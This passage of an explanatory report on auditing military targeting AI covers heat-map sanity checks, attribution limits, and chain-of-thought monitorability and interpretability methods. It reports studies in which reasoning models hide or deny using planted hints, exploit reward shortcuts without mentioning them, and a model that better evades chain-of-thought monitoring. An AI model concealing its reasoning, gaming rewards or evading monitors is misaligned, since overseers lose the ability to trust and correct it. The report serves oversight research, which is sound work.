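Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that sorts many heat maps into groups with similar patterns. For the older classifier, it found four ways of recognizing a horse:

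- a horse with its rider
- a tag on an upright picture
- a tag on a wide picture
- hurdles and other riding equipment

It also exposed a fault in the neural network, the model that had seemed sound. The network takes only square images, so software had added padding at the edges of the photographs. In airplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an airplane. People had already looked through heat maps for all 20 types of object and missed the problem.

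### Maps that barely change when the weights do

Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple test of whether a heat map depends on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains the trained model should look very different after the weights are replaced.

Scrambling the network's layers changed the maps of the plain gradient and those from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last image-processing layer and produces a coarser map. Another method, guided backpropagation, works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps did not change, however many layers the researchers scrambled, and they strongly resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

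People like these maps because they are crisp and highlight the right object. But an edge detector would also outline a bird, so a map with a neat outline doesn't show that the network recognized the bird by its shape. With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network's layers, although the positive and negative signs of the values behind the colors no longer matched the original ones. An analyst looking at a map without signs could easily have missed the difference.

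The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95 percent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation maps for these networks still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's results depend on the task and the data. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so an accurate map had to highlight that object. Guided backpropagation passed this version. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful elsewhere, and passing on one set of images is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

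*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the randomization tests to detectors like those in Maven. It tests each detector together with the method used to explain it, which seems the right approach. The Pentagon could easily do the same with its own detectors and imagery, since the main test needs only a copy of the model and random numbers. A committee that receives a heat map could reasonably ask for the test results.

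### The same explanation for different models

A map can depend on the weights and still mislead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that give each input a share of the credit for an output. Their theorem covers Integrated Gradients and another widely used method called SHAP. Both satisfy a rule called completeness:

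sum of all the shares = score for this image − score for a baseline, such as a blank image

They also satisfy a rule called linearity. If a model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's share depends only on its own contribution.

Completeness sounds like good bookkeeping, but it causes trouble even for a model with one input. Suppose the input is the number of vehicles beside a building, and the score is 0.2 with no vehicles and 0.8 with ten. Taking zero vehicles as the baseline, completeness requires that the vehicles get a share of 0.6. Three quite different models could fit those numbers:

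- In one, the score keeps rising as more vehicles arrive.
- In another, it peaks at eight vehicles and then falls, because a large number of vehicles suggests a supermarket parking lot.
- In a third, it is flat between five and fifteen vehicles, so taking one away changes nothing.

An investigator who sees only the score of 0.6 can't tell which model produced it, and so can't say whether the building would have scored lower with one fewer truck.

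The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. If someone uses the shares to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature, the method can't guarantee a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate, so its guarantee is no better than that of a coin toss. This holds for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, without further assumptions about the data or training.

That is a worst-case result, and real training might not produce such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient did better on some tables of numbers, but on images every method was close to chance. However, the images were small, such as handwritten digits, and the questions were about single pixels.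 A truck is much bigger than a pixel, so a heat map might still be able to pick one out, but someone has to demonstrate that.

The paper's remedy is to run the model many times with the feature changed. For a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would give a detection rate above 90 percent with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change. At one run per second, that takes under six hours. But the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could get the same guarantee for a whole truck. Investigators would have to replace the truck in the image with something else and accept a less certain answer.

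Another solution is to give credit to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution to separate features can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attribution to groups works better. This would help with the hypothetical building. Without the old map entry, its appearance and the trucks produce a mark only in combination, so it makes more sense to give the pair a joint share of the credit than to divide the credit between them.

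### DARPA's explainable AI program

The Pentagon recognized this problem years before the Iran war. DARPA, its advanced research agency, presented a plan for explainable AI to potential contractors in August 2016 (Gunning, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*), and the four-year program began in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that a user should be able to say, "I know why you erred."

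Eleven of the program's teams built systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. One of the program's two problem areas was close to what Maven does. Software searches large amounts of video and images and gives analysts recommendations, often including false alarms, and the analysts decide which ones to report. The evaluation plan had people do tasks with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a conventional system. Evaluators would measure whether people liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed the task better and knew when to trust the system. The prediction measure comes closest to testing faithfulness, because an explanation that misreports how a system works should usually make the system's next output harder to predict.

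*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a summary by DARPA program manager Turek, reports that the studies had about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of whom took part under a researcher's guidance. People preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting them could also worsen performance. Turek gives no overall figure for how much people's decisions improved.

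A team at Berkeley used explanations to check whether a classifier was relying on the right parts of an image, which raised its accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures from 87.5 to 88.9 percent. This improved the software's answers, not anyone's judgment. In another study, radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm identified collapsed lungs could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. An analyst could likewise learn exactly when a detector will mark a building and still not know whether the building is military.

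Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), asked people to judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either alone. Adding explanations did not improve their results further, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The tasks used text rather than images, and DARPA found, by contrast, that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Even so, adding heat maps to an analyst's screen might not reduce automation bias, and might increase it.

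### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions shouldn't rely on opaque models with explanations attached. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that perfectly matched the original model would make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. She recommends instead building models that people can read, like the one that exposed the asthma rule in the pneumonia project.

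She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. In criminal justice, a few rules about age and past offenses predict rearrest about as well as a proprietary program called COMPAS. She objects that heat maps show where the relevant pixels are but not what the model does with them. In her example, a photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence that it is a husky looks much like the map for a flute.

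The usual reply is that her best examples start from inputs that already have names, such as age, while a detector starts from pixels. Gunning and Aha wrote that the most accurate methods are often the least explainable, and DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* described a plan to offer developers a range of tradeoffs between performance and explainability. The reply is plausible for raw imagery, but Gunning and Aha supported it with a graph they called "notional," meaning it didn't plot measurements.

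Rudin and her colleagues have tried to answer the objection with image models that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a model might mark a building because its roof resembles a particular barracks roof in the training data. On photographs of birds, their model was nearly as accurate as a conventional network. An analyst could look at the two roofs and disagree, which is an advantage over a heat map. But learned layers still calculate the resemblance, and they might be matching the roofs' shadows.

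*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a network designed to show how each patch of an image affects its classification. Randomizing the network's weights greatly changed its maps, so it passed the kind of test that guided backpropagation had failed. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the maps depend on the weights. For targeting, the Pentagon would need to compare a readable detector with an opaque one on its own imagery. If the readable detector made no more errors, there would be little reason to prefer the opaque one. If it wrongly marked twice as many civilian buildings, London's argument for the more accurate system would be hard to reject.

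### A heat map of the building

If a committee gets the detector's heat map for the hypothetical building and the map shows the trucks next door in bright red, investigators have a good lead to test in a replay. Until they run one, the committee knows only that one method assigned those pixels a lot of influence.

If the walls are red instead, the map is harder to interpret. The detector may have responded to the building's length, the wall around it or the shape of its shadow, and a school could have all of these. Coarse maps also can't reliably separate the walls from the trucks. In many common networks, each cell of the last image-processing layer corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimeters, that square is nearly 10 meters wide, so a truck parked close to the building could fall in the same cell as its wall.

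A heat map can't show the old map entry in the database because the entry isn't in the picture. Suppose the detector gave the building a score of 0.44, below the threshold, and the platform put it on the target list only because of the database. Software could still make a heat map for that score, and the walls might still be red. A committee that saw the heat map without the log would probably blame the detector for a mistake in the database.

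Heat maps may be more useful to Congress in large numbers. The Pentagon could make one for each of several thousand detections and sort them into groups, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses. If the detections in one group appeared to depend on nearby vehicles, testers could confirm this by editing some of the images, then measure that group's error rate separately. They would not need to suspect vehicles in advance. The table of groups and error rates would contain no satellite images, so the Pentagon could more easily give it to a committee in unclassified form.

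## The written reasoning of language models

A language model can write several pages of steps before it recommends a target, whereas an image detector produces no words and any explanation of its output has to come from a separate tool. Researchers call the language model's text a *chain of thought*, and it looks like the internal reasoning an overseer would want to read. The text influences the model's recommendation, but factors that don't appear in it can also do so.

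### How a chain of thought arises

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input, so if the model writes "the map entry dates from 2016," those words can change the recommendation that follows.

Users of early models got chains of thought by adding an instruction such as "think step by step." Newer *reasoning models* write them without the instruction because of how developers train them. The developer gives the model many problems whose answers software can check, then adjusts the weights so that text leading to correct answers becomes more likely. In the purest form of this training, nobody grades the chain itself, so it needn't list everything that affected the answer.

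*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why writing helps a model with long calculations. A model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. In the usual design, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token. A long calculation in which each step depends on the previous result therefore has to go through the text at some point, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

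A short calculation doesn't need the text. The whole prompt stays available to the model at every token, so an old map entry can affect a recommendation in two ways:

- map entry → chain of thought → recommendation
- map entry → recommendation

The chain doesn't show the direct route. It also covers only the language model, so even when it accurately records that the model relied on a detector's label, it can't show why the detector produced that label.

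### Why overseers would want it

A chain of thought is ordinary text, so committee staff with no technical training could search it for the word "school" and, if the department declassified it, read it aloud at a hearing. It takes up little storage, like the other text in a decision log, but there could be too much for staff to read. If each chain ran to 2,000 words, a campaign with 340 targets a day would produce 680,000 words a day, more than *War and Peace* contains. AI companies handle this volume by having a second model read the chains and flag suspicious ones.

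Researchers have also presented chains of thought as a way to interpret models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did this. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did. They argue that a chain isn't enough to interpret a model without a separate check of what drives the output. Under one of their criteria, which is easy to apply, a statement in the chain wasn't a reason for the answer if someone can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer.

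### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought reports the real cause of an answer by planting a cause themselves. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some prompts, they reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. In others, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. According to Barez and colleagues, the models argued in detail for the wrong answers without mentioning the bias that had led to them.

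Those were not reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave each model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One type of hint was a remark attributed to a Stanford professor. Another put the answer in the question's metadata, and a third presented the answer as obtained through unauthorized access to a system.

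When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude's chain mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39 percent of the time. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed chain isn't necessarily complete. The researchers also trained models in settings where a planted shortcut earned the reward. The models learned to use the shortcut, but in most of these settings their chains mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

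In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. The share of chains that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. As with error rates, a figure for one model does not reliably predict the figure for its replacement. The result also depends on the judge. Young used three methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. If an official says that a model's chain gives the real reason 80 percent of the time, Congress should ask who or what judged the chains.

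Some chains of thought contain false statements as well as omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although they had used the hint. Such a denial is worse than silence because it could lead an investigator to rule out a real cause.

### Whether an omission makes a chain unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses unfaithful chains with incomplete ones. A model's calculation is spread over a huge number of activations, and any text short enough to read must leave most of it out. On their three fairly small models, the hint test classified at least 80 percent of chains as unfaithful. When they replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and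 in 60 percent in one setting. The chains in those cases had contributed to the answer even though they never mentioned the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains for each question. When given the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning the hint, that chance would need to be only about 13 percent, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. The log of a real strike would contain only one chain, although investigators who replay the case can generate more.

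Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata. That is a bad sign for targeting, because a language model would probably receive an outdated map entry as a database field, which is more like metadata than a professor's advice.

The distinction between an unfaithful chain of thought and an incomplete one is fair for judging how well a model explains itself, but it matters less for investigating a strike. If the chain leaves out the outdated map entry, the committee has missed the error that somebody needs to correct either way.

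### When the model needs the text

Korbak and his co-authors, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, accept that chains of thought are incomplete. They focus on *monitorability*, which is how well someone can detect particular facts about a model's behavior from what it writes. They still consider chains of thought valuable because even an incomplete one can reveal misbehavior. For example, models that exploit a flaw in a test often write things like "Let's hack" first.

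Models may write out their reasoning because they can't do the task otherwise, or merely because they tend to. Most hint tests examine only the tendency, since a model can choose the option a professor named without working anything out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites research by Scott Emmons and colleagues, which found that on sufficiently difficult tasks the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation and so reveals some of it. In 2025, Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing. The written reasoning almost always showed that the models had used the hints.

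OpenAI reached a similar conclusion with a larger set of tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor. (This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about long chains. OpenAI was measuring what happens when a model does more reasoning, while Anthropic compared the chains that mentioned a hint with those that didn't.)

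OpenAI also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This made detection easier, especially when the monitor could read both the new chain and answer. Investigators could do the same after a strike if somebody had saved the original prompt and chain. They should treat the reply as new evidence to test, because the model generates it after the event.

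These results suggest that a chain of thought is more trustworthy when a targeting task takes several steps, such as working out whether three reports with conflicting times describe the same convoy. Copying the word "military" from a database takes hardly any steps, so a chain of thought is least dependable for the type of error that press reports describe at Minab, where the main targeting database was out of date.

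Investigators can learn more from what a chain of thought mentions than from what it omits. If it includes the sentence "this entry is from 2016 and may be outdated," they know that the model's text contained a warning and can ask whether anyone read it. They learn very little about whether the entry mattered if the chain never mentions it.

### The decline in monitorability in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* called this limitation reassuring, because a model that can't control what goes into its chain of thought is less able to keep evidence of misbehavior out.

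By September, OpenAI was reporting the opposite trend. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely released model, stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. It isn't publicly known whether the OpenAI models in Maven include Astra.

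Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report monitorability. OpenAI reported the decline in monitorability but hasn't reversed it. The system card for a later version describes that model as better than the original Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

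Outsiders have speculated that Astra uses a *looped* design, which runs each token through the same layers several times and so allows more calculation between written words. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested small looped models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. More loops made the written reasoning less informative on some tasks when the prompt told the model to conceal a cue, but looped models weren't less monitorable overall than comparable ordinary models. So looping alone doesn't explain the decline, at least in small models.

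In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) looked for broader causes by measuring how well models solve problems without a written chain of thought and how well they control the chain when they write one. Better initial training and some design changes improved models' ability to solve problems without a chain, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over it. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but conclude that chains will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. If they are right, the Pentagon could upgrade to a model with a lower error rate and get less informative records from it.

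Congress could make models' chains of thought less faithful by asking to see them. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to write acceptable-looking chains may have this effect. They worry that showing chains to users would put legal and reputational pressure on companies to train models this way, so they make no recommendation on whether companies should show them. Companies that expect their models' chains to be quoted at a hearing would have the same incentive. A committee could limit this risk by requesting chains for particular investigations without setting standards for how a good chain should read.

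### The raw chain and the summary

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary written by a model instead of the raw chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons. Other developers have adopted similar policies, though some still provide the full text. The chain of thought is itself an account of the model's reasoning, so a summary is one step further removed, and its readers cannot see what the summarizing model left out.

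No public measurement shows how much the summaries in military systems omit. The nearest evidence compares raw chains with final answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which open-weight models had followed a misleading hint, and searched both texts for words related to it:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Raw chain only | 55.4 percent |
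| Raw chain and answer | 32.4 percent |
| Answer only | 0.5 percent |
| Neither | 11.8 percent |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the words appeared in 93 percent of the raw chains and in none of the 819 answers. The word search was crude because its terms, such as "source" and "pattern," can appear by coincidence. A chain can also mention a hint without giving it as a reason. The 32.4 and 55.4 percent figures show how much a reader could lose without the raw chain, but for these reasons they are not rates of faithful explanation.

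The reasoning text available to a military customer depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows. If the Pentagon runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the raw chain of thought is ordinary output that it can save in full. With a closed model, the customer may receive only the answer and a summary. Some commercial services can also return the raw chain encrypted, so the customer's software can send it back with the next question but the customer's staff can't read it. On a classified network, the developer's staff may not have access to the chain either.

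An auditor can collect only what one of these parties kept. The arrangements for Maven aren't public, so an inspector general who asks for "the model's reasoning" might receive a summary without realizing it. The request should specify the raw chain of thought and ask whether each text in the file was written by a person, the model that made the recommendation, or another model.

### A written recommendation for the building

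Suppose the platform gives a language model a 2016 map entry that lists the hypothetical building as military, a detector's "barracks" label for the building, and a report of army trucks next door. The model recommends the building as a target. Its raw chain includes the barracks label and the trucks but not the map entry.

Investigators replay the case 100 times with the map entry and 100 times without it. The model recommends the building as a target in 95 runs with the entry and 20 without it. The entry clearly affects the recommendation, although the original chain of thought didn't show this.

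They then read the chains from the 95 recommendations and find that 38, or 40 percent, give the entry as a reason. To judge whether that is low, they have to allow for recommendations the model would have made anyway. Wang and colleagues use a score that does this:

share of recommendations due to the entry = (95 − 20) ÷ 95 = 79 percent

monitorability score = 40 ÷ 79 = 0.51

The highest possible score is 1, which would mean that the chains cited the entry at least as often as it made the difference. Here they cited it only about half as often as they should have. The Pentagon could calculate a score for each type of input, such as map entries, detector labels and intercepted messages, and give Congress the results without releasing the chains. Its testers could start from the data and code OpenAI has published for some of its own monitorability tests, but they would still have to decide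 which inputs to test.

Investigators who have the raw chain and can run the model from an edited copy could also test the reasons the chain does give. They could change "army trucks are parked next door" to "no army trucks are parked next door" and let the model continue. If it still recommends the building, the sentence about the trucks probably made little difference. But the edited sentence would contradict the report in the prompt, so investigators would also need to change the report and compare the results. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests in 2023, cutting chains short and inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. Investigators couldn't run these tests on a summary, because the recommendation never depended on the summary's words.

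## Examining the inside of a model

Editing a language model's chain of thought changes only its words. Investigators who have the weights can also read and change the activations from which the model computes each word, and they can do the same with an image detector. The methods range from training a simple classifier on the activations to tracing a computation step by step. The simple methods are currently the most reliable, but investigators can use them only to answer questions they have already thought to ask.

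### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out whether they contain a particular piece of information. For the hypothetical building, investigators might ask whether the detector's activations register army trucks next door. They would take these steps:

1. Collect pictures of buildings with and without trucks nearby, and label them.
2. Run each picture through the detector and save the activations from one layer.
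3. Train the probe to predict the label from the saved activations.
4. Test the probe on new pictures.

A real layer has thousands of activations. In an example with only two, *a₁* and *a₂*, training might produce this probe:

probe score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(3a₁ − a₂ − 3)))

| Picture | a₁ | a₂ | Trucks nearby? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training picture 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | yes | 0.92 |
| Training picture 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | yes | 0.65 |
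| Training picture 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | no | 0.29 |
| Training picture 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | no | 0.06 |
| The hypothetical building | 1.8 | 0.9 | yes | 0.82 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe gets all five right. Training sets only the probe's own three numbers and leaves the detector unchanged.

Four training pictures would be far too few in practice. A probe with more weights than training pictures can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so it should be judged only by its results on new pictures. Those results can also mislead, because a probe, like a detector, can learn an accidental pattern in its training pictures.

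Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem in 2025 when they trained probes to detect harmful requests in the activations of Gemma 2, an open-weight language model. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which also differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. After removing these differences, the researchers trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The probe was still almost perfect on the test, which included harmful requests disguised in ways it had never seen and harmless requests that looked harmful.

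A probe's failure can also be informative. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this than any number of sample conversations. If a layer's activations contained nothing that distinguished schools from barracks, later layers couldn't distinguish them either, unless they received other input. But one failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because the activations may hold it in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

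A successful probe shows that information about the trucks is present in the activations, but not that the detector uses it to mark the building.

### Interventions

To find out whether the detector uses the information, investigators can use the probe to choose how to change the activations, then let the model finish its calculation. Lowering *a₁* by 0.9 and raising *a₂* by 0.3 takes the building's activations from (1.8, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.2). The probe's score drops from 0.82 to 0.18, as if there were no trucks.

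What happens next depends on the rest of the detector. Here are two possible detectors, each of which converts *z* into a score with the usual formula:

| Rest of the detector | Score before | Score after | Still marked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2a₁ − 2.6 | 0.73 | 0.31 | no |
| z = a₁ + 3a₂ − 3.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | yes |

The two detectors have the same activations, probe result and original score, so only the intervention shows that the trucks affect one detector's score but not the other's.

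An intervention doesn't require anyone to paint over the trucks and fill the gap convincingly, as a replay does. But the altered activations may still be a combination that no real picture produces, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Investigators can check by making equally large changes in random directions. If those lower the score just as much, the original drop is little evidence that the trucks mattered. The direction may also represent more than trucks, such as any large parked vehicle. And as in a replay, removing the trucks will change nothing if another cause would have been enough by itself.

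Interventions do work on image networks. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), David Bau and colleagues studied a network that classifies scenes. When they switched off 20 of the 512 units in one layer, the network could tell ski resorts from other places only a little better than by guessing. Some of the most important units for this task responded to snow and mountains. A ski resort is a building recognized partly by its surroundings, so the experiment is close to the question about the trucks, although the network worked on ordinary photographs and didn't draw boxes around objects.

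### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and these interventions require somebody to suspect the trucks first. Researchers would prefer to read whatever concepts are there directly from a model's activations, and occasionally they can. *Zoom In* (Chris Olah and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in an image network that responded to cars. It combined units for windows, car bodies and wheels, with the windows at the top and the wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, though, the network spread the car information across several units that mainly responded to dogs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, known as *superposition*, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

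A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few *features* chosen from a long list:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is the strength of that feature for the current input. In a common version, training adjusts the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

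reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second part pushes most of the strengths to zero, and *λ* sets how hard it pushes. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs for which it is strongest.

The names can suggest more certainty than the method provides. For the building's activations of (1.8, 0.9), one autoencoder might give

1.5 × (1, 0.2) + 0.6 × (0.5, 1)

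and researchers might name the two directions "trucks" and "walled compound." Another might give 0.9 × (2, 1), with that direction named "military base." Both sums reproduce the activations exactly. A committee could therefore hear that the detector responded to trucks and a wall, or that it recognized a military base, depending on which autoencoder the investigators had trained.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder's results against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, and they recovered only 9 percent of those features.

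Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, as described above. The best single feature couldn't even fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. The team decided to give basic research on the method lower priority.

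The test was based on the assumption that a classifier built on a few nameable concepts would perform better on new data. That assumption could be wrong even if the features were perfect, so the result is stronger evidence against using autoencoders as detectors than against using them to understand a model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also defends using autoencoders to change a model's behavior by strengthening a feature. On a standard benchmark, this method nearly matched a lightly retrained reference model, but only after researchers had used labeled examples to choose the features.

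Autoencoders may be most useful for suggesting what to test. The DeepMind team discovered the formatting differences between its collections by using them. But simpler methods may be enough for this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that such methods detected accidental patterns of this kind about as well as autoencoders did.

### Words that a model could say

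Anthropic researchers took a different approach in July 2026. Instead of training a list of features, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used the words in the model's own vocabulary. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, works roughly as follows:

1. For one layer, software calculates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, for the current token and later ones.
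2. It averages the results over 1,000 varied prompts.
3. It applies this average effect to the activations from the prompt under study and converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The output is a ranked list of words that those activations generally make the model more likely to write, though it may never write them in this case. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. When it was partway through the word "crookedly," the list showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven," neither of which appeared in the sentence.

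The researchers then tested whether these representations affect what the model writes. They told it to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Just before it answered "Soccer," that word ranked high on the list. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby." Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

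Another test split the model's usual representation of each item into the directions that the lens associates with words and everything else. The word directions accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the representation's variance, but swapping them worked in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest.

These results make the lens a good tool for finding out what a model could report. But a model can act on information without using the reportable version of it, which limits what overseers can learn from the lens. Anthropic published outside responses to the work as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache single out an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a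 Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave the franc as the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

Similarly, if investigators removed a targeting model's reportable representation of "military" and asked what a building was, the model's answer might change while its ranking of the building stayed the same, so they would need to measure the ranking itself.

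Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them. He also expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, as nearly all existing methods do. One reason is that the lens looks for single tokens, and many concepts, such as "disused army depot," take several.

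Even so, the lens could help an investigation like the one into the Minab strike. When Anthropic's researchers gave the model fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared on the list, though the model didn't necessarily write them. If "outdated" or "school" appeared on the list while a model was processing a map entry, investigators would have a good reason to look further, but they would learn little if neither word appeared.

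### Tracing a computation

Nanda distinguishes methods for finding a model's variables from methods for finding its algorithm. If a model represents trucks, that representation is a variable, and the algorithm is how the model computes it from the input and then uses it. Researchers use tracing to try to recover part of the algorithm, and the best-known example is Anthropic's work from March 2025.

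Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a *replacement model*, which imitates the original but does part of the calculation with features that people can often name. For each prompt, they add corrections for whatever the imitation gets wrong, and they copy from the original where each token draws information from. Software then draws a graph that links the words of the prompt, the active features and the next word. Each link has a number:

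contribution of one feature to another = strength of the first feature × weight of the connection

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. The software removes the less important features, which cuts the number of features by a factor of about ten and loses about 20 percent of the behavior that the graph explains. Tens of thousands of links can still remain. Researchers then group related features by hand to make a simple diagram, which they test by suppressing features in the original model.

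*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, using 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin," although "Texas" wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento." The graph also connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin," so the model had used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

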